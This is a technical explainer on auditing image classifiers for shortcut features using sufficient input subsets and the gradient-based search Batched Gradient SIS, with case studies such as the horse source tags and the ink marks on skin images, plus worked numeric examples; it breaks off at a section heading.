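# Using gradient-based input search to audit classifiers for shortcut features

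## What the audit looks for

Gradient-based input search finds which parts of an input a trained classifier relies on. An auditor starts with a complete input, such as a photograph, and repeatedly removes the pieces that matter least to the model's output, until only a small part remains that still produces the same confident answer. That part may be the object in the picture. If it is a strip of background or a scatter of dots, the classifier could be reaching correct answers through what researchers call a shortcut, a cue unrelated to the task.

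A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list (horse or car, benign or malignant). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each label, called the class probability. Its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. Answers given with a confidence of 0.99 are not necessarily right 99 times in 100. Developers judge a classifier mainly by its held-out test accuracy, which is the share of examples it labels correctly in labelled data set aside before training.

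### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually split their data at random, so a cue that correlates with a label in the training set also correlates with it in the test set. A model that has learned the cue can therefore score as well on the test set as one that has learned the task.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures showing twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and draws a linear boundary between the summaries. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.60 and the Fisher vector model 80.45. Average precision is higher when a model ranks pictures with the object above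 pictures without it. The researchers then computed heatmaps that divide each model's output among the pixels. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this source tag.

Two edits confirmed the finding. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it a horse. They reported that nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. Only a fifth of the pictures had the tag, too few to explain a score of 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the model also used hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, which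 shows that a single class can have several shortcuts.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles on clean skin but 45.8% of the same moles with ink, raising false alarms from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, it cleared 97.2%, with three false alarms.

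The paired design makes this strong evidence that the ink raised the melanoma scores. The cropped images are harder to interpret. The classifier did better on them than on the clean ones, so cropping must have removed or changed something besides ink. Winkler and colleagues raise the possibility that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. *Global Saliency* (2019) reports that in a different collection, of 12,563 clinical photographs, ink appeared on 58% of melanomas, 48% of moles and 74% of basal cell carcinomas, which makes it a weak cue for telling melanomas from moles in that collection.

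A better-known version of the story involves rulers instead of ink. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) retells it: a cancer classifier did well on its benchmark by detecting rulers, which dermatologists had put in the picture because they already suspected cancer. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) annotated seven such artefacts, including rulers and ink, in 3,466 images from two collections and found that their distribution differed between the two. A classifier that relied on these artefacts could therefore work on one collection and fail on the other.

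An earlier experiment shows how much information about the label can be found outside the object being classified. For *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), researchers blanked out the inside of each lesion, then its border, then the area that revealed its size. Networks trained on what was left still classified the lesions much better than chance, and an ordinary test score would have counted those answers as correct.

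### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In the paper's example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes equally well, so testing on similar pictures can't show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

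The definition leaves the choice of the intended rule to human judgement. Shape is the right rule because people mean shape when they say "star". Nothing in the training pictures favours it, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. In what follows, "shortcut" refers to the cue itself, which predicts the label in the benchmark data but is not part of what the label means, and so can fail elsewhere. The older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was actually following the facial expressions of his questioners.

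In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose a formal definition of "shortcut". They argue that the word needs one because researchers have used it in at least three ways: for features that fail when the data shift, features with no causal link to the label, and features that tiny perturbations can disrupt. Their definition compares two features for a given model. The horse pictures, treated as a yes-or-no task, show how it works.

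Take all pairs of pictures that agree on whether a horse is present and differ in whether a tag is present. For each pair write 1 if the model gives the same output twice and 0 if it does not, then subtract 1 if the true labels match. The average is $S_{tag}$. Now take the pairs that agree on the tag and differ on the horse, and compute $S_{horse}$ in the same way. The tag is a shortcut relative to the horse if $S_{tag} < S_{horse}$, and the size of the bias is

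$$\frac{S_{horse} - S_{tag}}{2}.$$

A model that relies only on the tag changes its output when it should not, so $S_{tag} = 0 - 1 = -1$, and keeps its output when it should change it, so $S_{horse} = 1 - 0 = 1$. Its bias is 1. A model that relies only on the horse scores 0 on both, and its bias is 0.

Under both definitions, detecting a shortcut requires finding or making inputs in which the cue appears without the label or the label without the cue. If every horse picture had a tag and no other picture did, there would be no conflicting pairs to average, just as no test on similar data can separate shape from location.

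The definitions differ in how easily a feature qualifies as a shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that if a perfectly correct "core" feature exists, then any model that is right some of the time and wrong some of the time has a shortcut relative to it. This condition is easy to meet because a model's own output, mistakes included, is a two-valued feature and will generally pass the test. The formal definition is useful for measuring reliance on a cue that the auditor can already name. Input search is used to find candidate cues in the first place.

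### Gradients, sufficiency and necessity

The search uses the input gradient to guess which features matter. A feature is one element of the input, such as a pixel or a word. The input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes slightly.

A hypothetical melanoma classifier uses three features: $x_1$ for a ruler at the edge of the photograph, $x_2$ for an irregular border on the growth, and $x_3$ for hair. It computes a score, $s = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - 1$, and converts it to a confidence, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. When all three features equal 1, the score is 7 and the confidence is 0.999. The gradient of $p$ with respect to each feature is the feature's weight times $p(1-p)$, which gives 0.0036 for the ruler, 0.0027 for the border and 0.0009 for the hair. A small change to the ruler feature therefore affects the confidence most, but all three effects are tiny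 because the confidence is already close to 1.

Removing a feature is a large change. If the replacement value (the number substituted for a removed feature) is 0, removing the ruler lowers the score to 3 and the confidence to 0.953. This drop of 0.046 is more than twelve times the gradient's estimate. Here the gradient gives the correct ranking of features but far too small an estimate of the effect.

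Lapuschkin and colleagues raise a related objection, that a gradient describes how the output varies around an input but does not explain what produced the output. They trained a network to play the video game Breakout, in which good players dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. As the network learned this strategy, their relevance heatmaps began to highlight the tunnel, but gradient maps of the same network did not. The comparison treats the heatmaps as the standard, which is open to dispute, but it is a fair warning against reading a gradient as an explanation. Batched Gradient SIS, the search method of Carter and colleagues, uses the gradient only to select which features to drop, then checks the model's confidence on the remaining features to determine whether they are sufficient.

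Carter and colleagues define sufficiency using $f_c(x)$, the probability the model gives to class $c$ on input $x$, and $x_S$, the same input with everything outside the subset $S$ masked. The subset is sufficient if $f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold that the auditor fixes beforehand. A feature is necessary if masking it alone lowers the confidence below $\tau$.

Sufficiency and necessity are different, though people often confuse them. In the toy photograph, let $\tau$ be 0.9. The ruler alone gives a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.953, so it is sufficient. Everything except the ruler gives the same score and confidence, so the ruler is not necessary. This photograph has two sufficient subsets, the ruler alone and the border together with the hair, and they share no features. A search that returned only the ruler would be correct, but it could easily lead a reader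 to conclude that the classifier ignores the growth.

### Overinterpretation and adversarial examples

Some sufficient subsets look meaningless to people. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier reaches a confident decision from such features. They ran the original, slower search on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, with a threshold of 0.99. On average, the sufficient subsets held fewer than 5% of the pixels, and the examples they print look like stray coloured dots.

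Overinterpretation and shortcuts overlap, but they are not the same. A source tag is a shortcut that anyone can recognise, which is why Carter and colleagues distinguish their finding from the horse case, though their opening example, the dermatologist's ruler, is just as recognisable. A pattern that looks like noise to a lay person may also be real evidence for the label rather than a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, and there a mismatch with human perception proves little.

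A sufficient subset can look meaningless to a person and still get a confident answer from the model, but it differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. An adversarial example adds information to the picture, while a sufficient subset keeps some of the original pixels unchanged, so whatever pattern the model responds to was apparently in the photograph from the start. This distinction holds for the pixels that are kept, but the masked picture as a whole is still artificial, since no camera produces a few dozen dots on a flat field, and the choice of replacement value can affect how the model reacts.

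### Four claims about a subset

An auditor who has found a strange-looking subset may want to make four claims about it, each of which needs its own evidence: that it is enough on its own for the model to make its prediction, that people see no meaning in it, that it predicts the label in the data, and that it produced the original decision.

Sufficiency is the easiest to show. The auditor keeps the subset, fills in the rest of the input with replacement values, and checks whether the model's confidence meets the threshold. The result holds only for that model, those replacement values and that threshold.

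To find out whether people see meaning in the subset, the auditor has to show it to some of them and ask what it depicts. The auditor's own failure to see meaning in it is poor evidence, because someone who has studied the full picture is no longer a fresh observer, and a dermatologist may recognise a texture that an engineer cannot.

Whether the subset predicts the label depends on the data, and the usual check is to train a new model on such subsets alone and test it on unseen ones. The experiment with the blanked-out lesions, which was a check of this kind, showed that the pictures contained usable label information outside the lesion, but not whether a network trained on whole pictures would use it. To call a cue a shortcut, an auditor needs this predictive evidence and a judgement about what the label means.

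To conclude that the classifier used the shortcut on a particular input, the auditor must also show that the subset produced the original decision. Sufficiency does not establish this, because one photograph may contain several sufficient subsets. Changing the cue in the full input and leaving the rest alone gives more direct evidence, as in the two edits to the source tag and the ink comparison on the same 130 growths. Even this test can miss a cue that the classifier used. In the toy photograph, removing the ruler does not change the diagnosis, because the border and the hair are enough to produce it.

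## How the gradient search finds a small sufficient subset

Batched Gradient SIS is a faster version of SIS (sufficient input subsets). *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced SIS, which needs only a model's outputs, so an auditor can run it without access to the classifier's inner workings. SIS is slow because it tries every possible removal before making one. The gradient version estimates the results of those trials instead, which makes the search practical for full-size photographs but gives up one of SIS's guarantees.

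### The original search

SIS has three parts. BackSelect orders the features for removal, FindSIS uses that order to build one sufficient subset, and SIScollection repeats both steps while the remaining features still reach the threshold.

BackSelect starts with every feature in place. It masks each feature in turn by substituting the replacement value, records the model's confidence, and restores the feature. It then permanently removes the feature whose absence leaves the confidence highest and places it on a stack, a list whose latest entry comes off first. It repeats this process with the remaining features until none are left.

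FindSIS begins with the whole input masked. It restores features from the top of the stack, starting with the last one removed, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are the sufficient subset.

The toy melanoma classifier, with its score of $4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - 1$ for ruler, border and hair, illustrates all three parts. With τ at 0.9, BackSelect removes the hair, then the border, then the ruler. FindSIS restores the ruler, which gives a confidence of 0.953, and stops. SIScollection then masks the ruler permanently. The border and hair together still give 0.953, so the search runs again on those two. The border alone gives 0.881, which is too low, so FindSIS also restores the hair. With all three features masked, the confidence is 0.269, so SIScollection stops with two subsets.

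Subsets in a collection never share a feature. Carter and colleagues impose this rule to limit the computation and to keep the number of subsets small enough to read. As a result, a collection can leave out sufficient subsets that overlap with those it contains. They also prove that masking every feature in the collection lowers the confidence below τ, unless the collection covers the whole input.

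BackSelect keeps removing features after the confidence drops below the threshold τ. Stopping there would save time, but the confidence can rise again when later removals take out features that counted against the label. FindSIS builds up from an empty input, so it returns the smallest subset on the path that reaches τ.

Masking any single feature in a subset found by SIS takes the confidence below τ. When BackSelect had reduced the input to this subset, it tested the removal of each remaining feature and chose the one that left the confidence highest. That removal must have taken the confidence below τ, because otherwise FindSIS would have stopped earlier, at the smaller subset. Every other removal leaves the confidence no higher, so it also takes it below τ.

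This property is weaker than being the smallest sufficient subset. Masking two members together might still leave the confidence high enough, and a different order of removal might lead to a smaller subset. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem. For $n$ features, even guaranteeing a size within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. Bassan and colleagues note that these results do not directly limit how quickly a heuristic such as SIS runs in practice. But the results mean that an auditor generally can't tell how much larger a subset is than the smallest one.

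The number of trials is a more immediate obstacle. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so BackSelect runs the model 1,024 times to choose the first pixel, 1,023 times to choose the second, and 524,800 times in total. Carter and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds per picture. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used pictures of 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, and the total becomes

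$$\frac{89{,}401 \times 89{,}402}{2} \approx 4.0 \text{ billion}.$$

At the speed measured on CIFAR-10, one picture would take two and a half to five and a half days, and ImageNet networks are slower to run. A GPU can run many of the trials within a round in parallel because they don't depend on each other, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

### Ranking pixels by gradient

Batched Gradient SIS makes two changes to BackSelect. It ranks all the remaining pixels with one gradient calculation instead of testing each one separately, and it then removes a batch of $k$ pixels.

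The ranking uses a mask $M$ with one entry per pixel, which is 0 if the pixel is kept and 1 if it is removed. The network receives the picture $x \odot (1-M)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so removed pixels become 0. Zero is the average colour because the researchers first shift the pixel values so that their mean over the data set is 0.

A mask entry is really either 0 or 1, but the formula also makes sense for values in between, which is what allows a derivative. Each pixel has three colour channels. After masking, channel $c$ of pixel $i$ has the value $u_{i,c} = x_{i,c}(1-M_i)$, which changes at the rate $-x_{i,c}$ as $M_i$ rises. The confidence $f$ in turn changes at the rate $g_{i,c} = \partial f/\partial u_{i,c}$, which is the input gradient for that channel. The chain rule multiplies the two rates, and since a single mask entry controls all three channels, the products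 add up:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i} = -\sum_{c} x_{i,c}\, g_{i,c}.$$

This number estimates how much the confidence would change if the search removed pixel $i$. A large positive value predicts a rise, a value near zero predicts little effect, and a large negative value predicts a steep fall. The search therefore removes the pixels with the largest values first. (If the replacement value is some $z$ other than 0, the factor $-x_{i,c}$ becomes $z_{i,c} - x_{i,c}$.)

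Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and input gradients of 0.02, 0.10 and −0.01. The products are 0.01, −0.02 and −0.01, which add up to −0.02. The derivative for removing the pixel is the negative of this sum, so removing it should raise the confidence by an estimated 0.02, and the search removes it early. The green channel has the largest gradient, but the pixel's rank depends on each gradient multiplied by its channel's value, including the sign.

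For a picture $x$ whose full confidence is at least τ, the search for one subset goes as follows.

1. Set every entry of $M$ to 0, so that the whole picture is in place.
2. Run the network forwards on $x \odot (1-M)$ and backwards once to get $\partial f/\partial M_i$ for every pixel.
3. Pick the $k$ remaining pixels with the largest values, set their mask entries to 1 and push them onto the stack as one batch.
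4. Go back to step 2 with the new mask, and continue until the whole picture is masked.
5. Take the top batch off the stack, restore its pixels and run the network. Repeat until the confidence reaches τ.
6. Return the pixels now in place.

Step 2 recalculates the gradient after every batch because removing some pixels can change how much the others affect the classifier's output. Step 3 must rank only the pixels still in place, since the formula also gives a value for pixels already removed.

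To find further subsets, the gradient version of SIScollection masks the subset it has just found and searches again. Two lines of the pseudocode in Carter and colleagues' supplement look like misprints, and anyone implementing it should check them. FindSIS returns a mask in which 1s mark the pixels outside the subset, but SIScollection adds that mask to the running one unchanged, which would remove everything except the subset. SIScollection also returns only the subsets found before the latest one, so a picture with a single sufficient subset would yield none. Neither problem affects a search for one subset per picture.

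With $k = 100$, the setting Carter and colleagues used on ImageNet, removing 89,401 pixels takes 895 gradient steps. Each step takes more computation than a plain run of the network because it includes a backward pass, but there are about 4.5 million times fewer steps than there were trials. The researchers processed 32 pictures at a time on ten graphics processors, and each group took one to two minutes.

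Besides losing some accuracy, the gradient search requires access to the model's gradients, which a company that offers its classifier only through a web interface will not normally provide.

### A worked example with six features

A classifier with six features computes the score

$$s = -3 + 4x_1x_2 + 3x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_5 - x_6$$

and converts it to a confidence with the same formula as before, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. All six features equal 1, the replacement value is 0 and τ is 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.197. The first two features matter only as a pair, and the sixth counts against the label. In a classifier with many labels, a feature like the sixth would be one that supports a rival label.

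The factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient is positive and the same for every feature, so the ranking can use the score alone. At the start, the mask derivatives for features 1 to 6 are −4, −4, −3, −0.5, −0.2 and +1. With $k = 1$, the search removes feature 6 first and continues as follows.

| Step | Features in place | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.7 | 0.976 |
| Remove 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 0.991 |
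| Remove 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Remove 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.0 | 0.982 |
| Remove 3 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Remove 1 | 2 | −3.0 | 0.047 |
| Remove 2 | none | −3.0 | 0.047 |

FindSIS goes back up the table, adding one feature at a time. Feature 2 alone gives a confidence of 0.047, features 1 and 2 give 0.731, and features 1, 2 and 3 give 0.982, which passes the threshold. The search returns {1, 2, 3}. The original SIS would return the same subset, and no smaller one suffices.

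With $k = 2$, the first batch is features 6 and 5, the second is 4 and 3, and the third is 1 and 2. FindSIS restores 1 and 2, but the confidence is still 0.731, so it also restores 3 and 4 together. It returns {1, 2, 3, 4} with a confidence of 0.989. The subset is sufficient, but it includes feature 4 only because that feature shared a batch with feature 3.

On ImageNet, this kind of surplus is small, at most 99 pixels in the last batch that FindSIS restores, or about 0.1% of the image. An auditor can trim it by testing the features in the returned subset one by one and dropping any whose removal leaves the confidence at τ or above. Once a full round of tests removes nothing, dropping any single remaining feature would push the confidence below τ, as with a subset from SIS.

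The example also shows why SIS removes features instead of adding them. A search that began with an empty input and always added the most helpful feature would start with feature 3. Features 1 and 2 have no effect alone, so the search would add 4 and 5 before either of them and end with five features instead of three. Carter and colleagues prefer backward selection because it always tests the remaining features together, so features that work only in combination don't appear useless at the start.

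### When the input contains the same cue twice

A different classifier has four features and the score

$$s = -3 + 6(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2) + 0.3x_3 + 0.3x_4.$$

The expression in brackets equals 1 if $x_1$, $x_2$, or both are present. The two are copies of one cue, such as a source tag printed in two corners of a photograph. With everything present, the score is 3.6 and the confidence is 0.973.

The input gradient for $x_1$ is $6(1 - x_2)$, which is 0 when the second copy is present. By symmetry, the gradient for $x_2$ is also 0. The two weak features each have a gradient of 0.3, so the mask derivatives are 0, 0, −0.3 and −0.3. Judged by these derivatives, the cue that drives the decision appears to be the least important part of the input.

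With $k = 2$, the search removes both copies in the first batch, which lowers the score to −2.4 and the confidence to 0.083. The second batch holds the weak features. FindSIS restores these first, but the confidence passes the threshold only after it restores both copies as well, so it returns the whole input.

With $k = 1$, the search removes only one copy, say $x_1$, and the confidence does not change. At the next step, the gradient for $x_2$ is 6, because nothing else now supplies the cue. The search therefore removes the two weak features first and leaves $x_2$ until last, and FindSIS returns $x_2$ alone with a confidence of 0.953. SIScollection would then find $x_1$ as a second subset. These results show that either tag is enough, whereas the result from the other setting, on the same classifier and input, suggests that the decision needs everything in the picture.

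A classifier may be able to do without either of two features as long as the other is present, and the gradient then fails to predict the effect of removing both. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that sensitivity differs from sufficiency, because a feature with a small gradient may be needed to preserve a prediction, while one with a large gradient may duplicate information found elsewhere in the image. Such partial duplication is probably common in photographs, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

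Setting $k$ to 1 does not solve every such problem. In the score $-3 + 6\min(1, 2x_1) + 0.3x_2 + 0.3x_3$, the main term is at its maximum when $x_1 = 1$, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 0 even though there is no second copy. The search therefore removes $x_1$ first, the confidence drops sharply, and FindSIS again returns the whole input. The original SIS computes the confidence without $x_1$ before choosing what to remove, so it keeps $x_1$ to the end and returns a subset of one feature.

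In all these cases the returned subset is still sufficient, because FindSIS stops only when the confidence reaches τ. But as Carter and colleagues acknowledge, it may be larger than a subset from the exhaustive search. A small subset from the gradient search is therefore stronger evidence in an audit than a large one. It proves that few pixels are enough under the chosen settings, whereas a large subset may mean only that the search missed a smaller one. Rerunning the search on a few pictures with a smaller $k$ is a practical way to check. At $k = 1$, an ImageNet picture takes 100 times as many gradient steps, which at the reported speed means two to three hours for a group of 32.

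### Subset sizes on CIFAR-10

Carter and colleagues ran the original search on every CIFAR-10 test picture for which the classifier's confidence on the full picture met the 0.99 threshold, and looked for one subset per picture. For ResNet18, a widely used image network, 8,596 of the 10,000 test pictures qualified, and the average subset held 2.53% of the pixels. The average was 2.36% over 7,829 pictures for ResNet20, a smaller network of the same type, and 2.18% over 9,048 pictures for VGG16, an older design. These averages amount to 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture.

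The networks were often more confident with most of the picture removed. When the researchers kept only the last 5% of pixels in the removal order, average confidence in the original label rose by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. In the six-feature example, confidence also rose when the search removed the feature that counted against the label. The search selects for this effect because it always removes whatever leaves the confidence highest. So high confidence on the remaining pixels is partly a product of the search, and it does not mean that those pixels were more convincing to the network than the full picture to begin with.

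Carter and colleagues also ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10 with $k = 1$. For the same ResNet18 network and threshold, it found subsets in different parts of the image from those the original search found. They argue that this does not affect their conclusion, because every subset passed the same test and people could not make sense of either kind. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that meaningless sufficient subsets exist, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know which pixels the network used, because the two searches return different subsets and both pass the threshold test. The result can also depend on how ties are broken. Tie-breaking determines which copy of the duplicated cue the search returns, and Carter and colleagues traced a pattern in the ResNet20 subsets to how their code broke ties.

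### Subset sizes and example pictures on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and used the gradient search on a pretrained Inception v3 network. The average subset contained 9.14% of the image, or roughly 8,200 pixels. FindSIS takes about 82 batches to restore that many.

Subset size varies widely between classes. Carter and colleagues averaged it by predicted class for the 23,080 validation pictures that Inception v3 labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. English foxhounds needed the most, at 40.0% of the picture on average, followed by bee eaters at 28.4% and trolleybuses at 27.7%. Bearskin hats needed 1.1%, bath towels 1.3% and wallets 1.4%. The network may need much of a foxhound to distinguish it from similar breeds, or the large subsets may come from a poor ranking. We can't separate these explanations using the sizes alone.

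The threshold, the search method and the networks all differed between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, so the figures are not evidence that either kind of network needs more of its input than the other.

Another result suggests that 9.14% is not typical of all ImageNet networks. Carter and colleagues ran the gradient BackSelect on the whole validation set and kept the last 10% of pixels in every picture, whatever the network's confidence. Inception v3 labelled 73.87% of these masked pictures correctly, compared with 77.21% of the originals. Its accuracy was only 0.75% when the 10% was chosen at random, so the search had selected pixels that mattered to the network. The accuracy of ResNet50, a deeper version of the networks used on CIFAR-10, fell from 76.13% on the originals to 45.14% with 10% of the pixels kept, and was 68.35% with 20% kept. Either ResNet50 depends on more of the picture,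 or the gradient ranks its pixels less well.

Carter and colleagues illustrate the ImageNet subsets with a few pictures. In a photograph labelled "pizza", most of the subset traces the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and they suggest that the network might do badly on pictures of other round things on tables. In a picture of a giant panda, the subset includes bamboo. In pictures of a traffic light and a street sign, the subset consists of pixels in the sky.

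Bamboo is a recognisable object that often appears near pandas, so the panda picture looks like an ordinary background shortcut, much like the source tag on the horse pictures. The patch of sky is harder to explain. It could carry a faint pattern typical of traffic-light photographs, or the network could be reacting to the shape the mask creates. The confidence test does not rule out this second explanation. Testing the prediction that the pizza classifier would fail on other tableware would require photographs of plates without pizza.

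Carter and colleagues also compared the order of removal with pixel saliency, a measure of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They had expected the search to keep the most salient pixels, but it often removed them first. Their ranking rule partly explains this. Saliency maps commonly show the size of the gradient and ignore its sign, so a pixel that strongly lowers the confidence looks as important as one that strongly raises it. The search removes the first kind early and keeps the second kind longer. In the six-feature example, feature 6 has a larger gradient than features 4 and 5, but it is removed first because its gradient is negative. Redundancy may also contribute, since removing a salient pixel does little harm if other pixels carry the same information. An auditor therefore cannot use a saliency map as a substitute for the search.

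### Vision transformers and more recent networks

Inception v3 and the ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and relate the patches to each other. Carter and colleagues ran the gradient search on one vision transformer, which labels 83.9% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly. The kept pixels in their illustration again look meaningless, and they conclude that this network overinterprets too. They give no average subset size for it, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, also tried the gradient search on vision transformers and warn that it can produce a confident subset for any label.

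Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Batched Gradient SIS on vision models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work measures sufficient subsets with other methods or runs SIS on older networks.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 pictures using ReX, a tool that does not use gradients. ReX covers blocks of the picture, checks which combinations keep the label, and splits those blocks into smaller ones. The average subset for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, was 5.4% of the picture, so a large and accurate model can also keep its answer on very little input. For Inception v3, the average was 23.9%, more than twice what Carter and colleagues found.

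The gap is larger than it looks because ReX applies a weaker test. The original label only has to stay on top, with no minimum confidence, so any subset that reaches a confidence of 0.9 also passes. ReX should therefore be able to stop at smaller subsets, yet it returned larger ones. Some of the difference may come from the pictures, since Kelly and colleagues did not restrict their sample to confident predictions, or from the network, since the two groups may have used differently trained copies. The search method is another likely cause, because ReX starts from blocks and tends to keep neighbouring pixels together, while the gradient search can pick single pixels from anywhere in the picture.

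Bassan and colleagues compared their own method with SIS, counting a subset as sufficient if it kept the original label, whatever the confidence. The average SIS subset contained 0.87% of the picture for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15% for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, where SIS took 262 seconds per picture. They must have used a coarser or approximate variant on ImageNet, because an exhaustive search of a picture at the usual ResNet50 size of 224 × 224 pixels would need about 1.26 billion trials, or nearly five million per second.

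Their results on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also need careful interpretation. SIS subsets averaged 2.35% of the image, but only 46.1% preserved the label when the researchers set all the other pixels to zero. A correct run of FindSIS checks every subset before returning it, so repeating the same check should always succeed. The most likely explanation is that the search and the test used different replacement values.

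## Other search methods and how they change the result

On CIFAR-10, the exhaustive search and the gradient search found different sufficient subsets for the same network. Other methods differ more widely. Some keep smooth patches of the image instead of single pixels, and one removes parts of the network's internal representation instead of parts of the image. The shape and position of a subset depend partly on the search method, so an auditor has to separate the effect of the search from the behaviour of the classifier.

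### Masks optimised by gradient descent

Batched Gradient SIS uses the gradient to choose pixels and then removes them outright. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used it to adjust a whole mask gradually. Their mask $m$ gives every pixel a value between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep), the reverse of the mask $M$ in the gradient search. The replacement is usually a blurred copy of the picture. To find a small region that preserves the label $c$, the optimiser minimises

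$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the masked picture and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, which equals the number of pixels kept if every value is 0 or 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of a pixel. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, keeping 100 more pixels costs 0.01, so it pays only if the confidence rises by more than that. Gradient descent starts from a rough mask and repeatedly changes every value a little in the direction that lowers the total. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 such steps.

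They call this the preservation game. Most of their published masks come from the deletion game, which minimises $\lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(x_m)$ to find the smallest region whose removal lowers the confidence. The two games can select different regions. In the toy melanoma classifier, the ruler alone preserves the diagnosis, but removing the ruler still leaves a confidence of 0.953. A deletion mask has to cover both the ruler and the border to lower the confidence to 0.5. An auditor who wants a sufficient subset therefore needs the preservation game, and must still check the result against τ, because the objective balances confidence against size without including a threshold.

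With nothing but these two terms, the optimiser tends to exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's pictures, a mask that should have deleted a pole drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead, and the network stopped recognising the picture. They made three changes to prevent this. The mask is a coarse grid of 28 × 28 cells, which they enlarge eight times and blur. Small random shifts stop it from depending on exact alignment with the picture. The third change is a penalty on differences between neighbouring cells, so that the deletion objective becomes

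$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + f_c(x_m),$$

with the last term averaged over the random shifts. Here $\nabla m(u)$ holds the differences between cell $u$ and its neighbours. The usual settings were $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$.

The new penalty largely determines the shape of the result. If every cell is either 0 or 1, the sum counts the sides where a kept cell meets a deleted one. A 10 × 10 block of deleted cells has 40 of these sides and a penalty of 0.4. A hundred isolated cells have 400 sides and a penalty of 4.0, which is more than any possible gain, since the confidence can fall by at most 1. In practice, softer mask edges can reduce the penalty, but it remains far larger for scattered dots than for a patch of the same area.

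A smooth mask can still expose a shortcut if the cue is a large object. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they blurred each object separately, blurring the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more. ImageNet's pictures for this label seem to contain more spoons than jars, though Fong and Vedaldi checked only some of the pictures.

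### Fixing the area in advance

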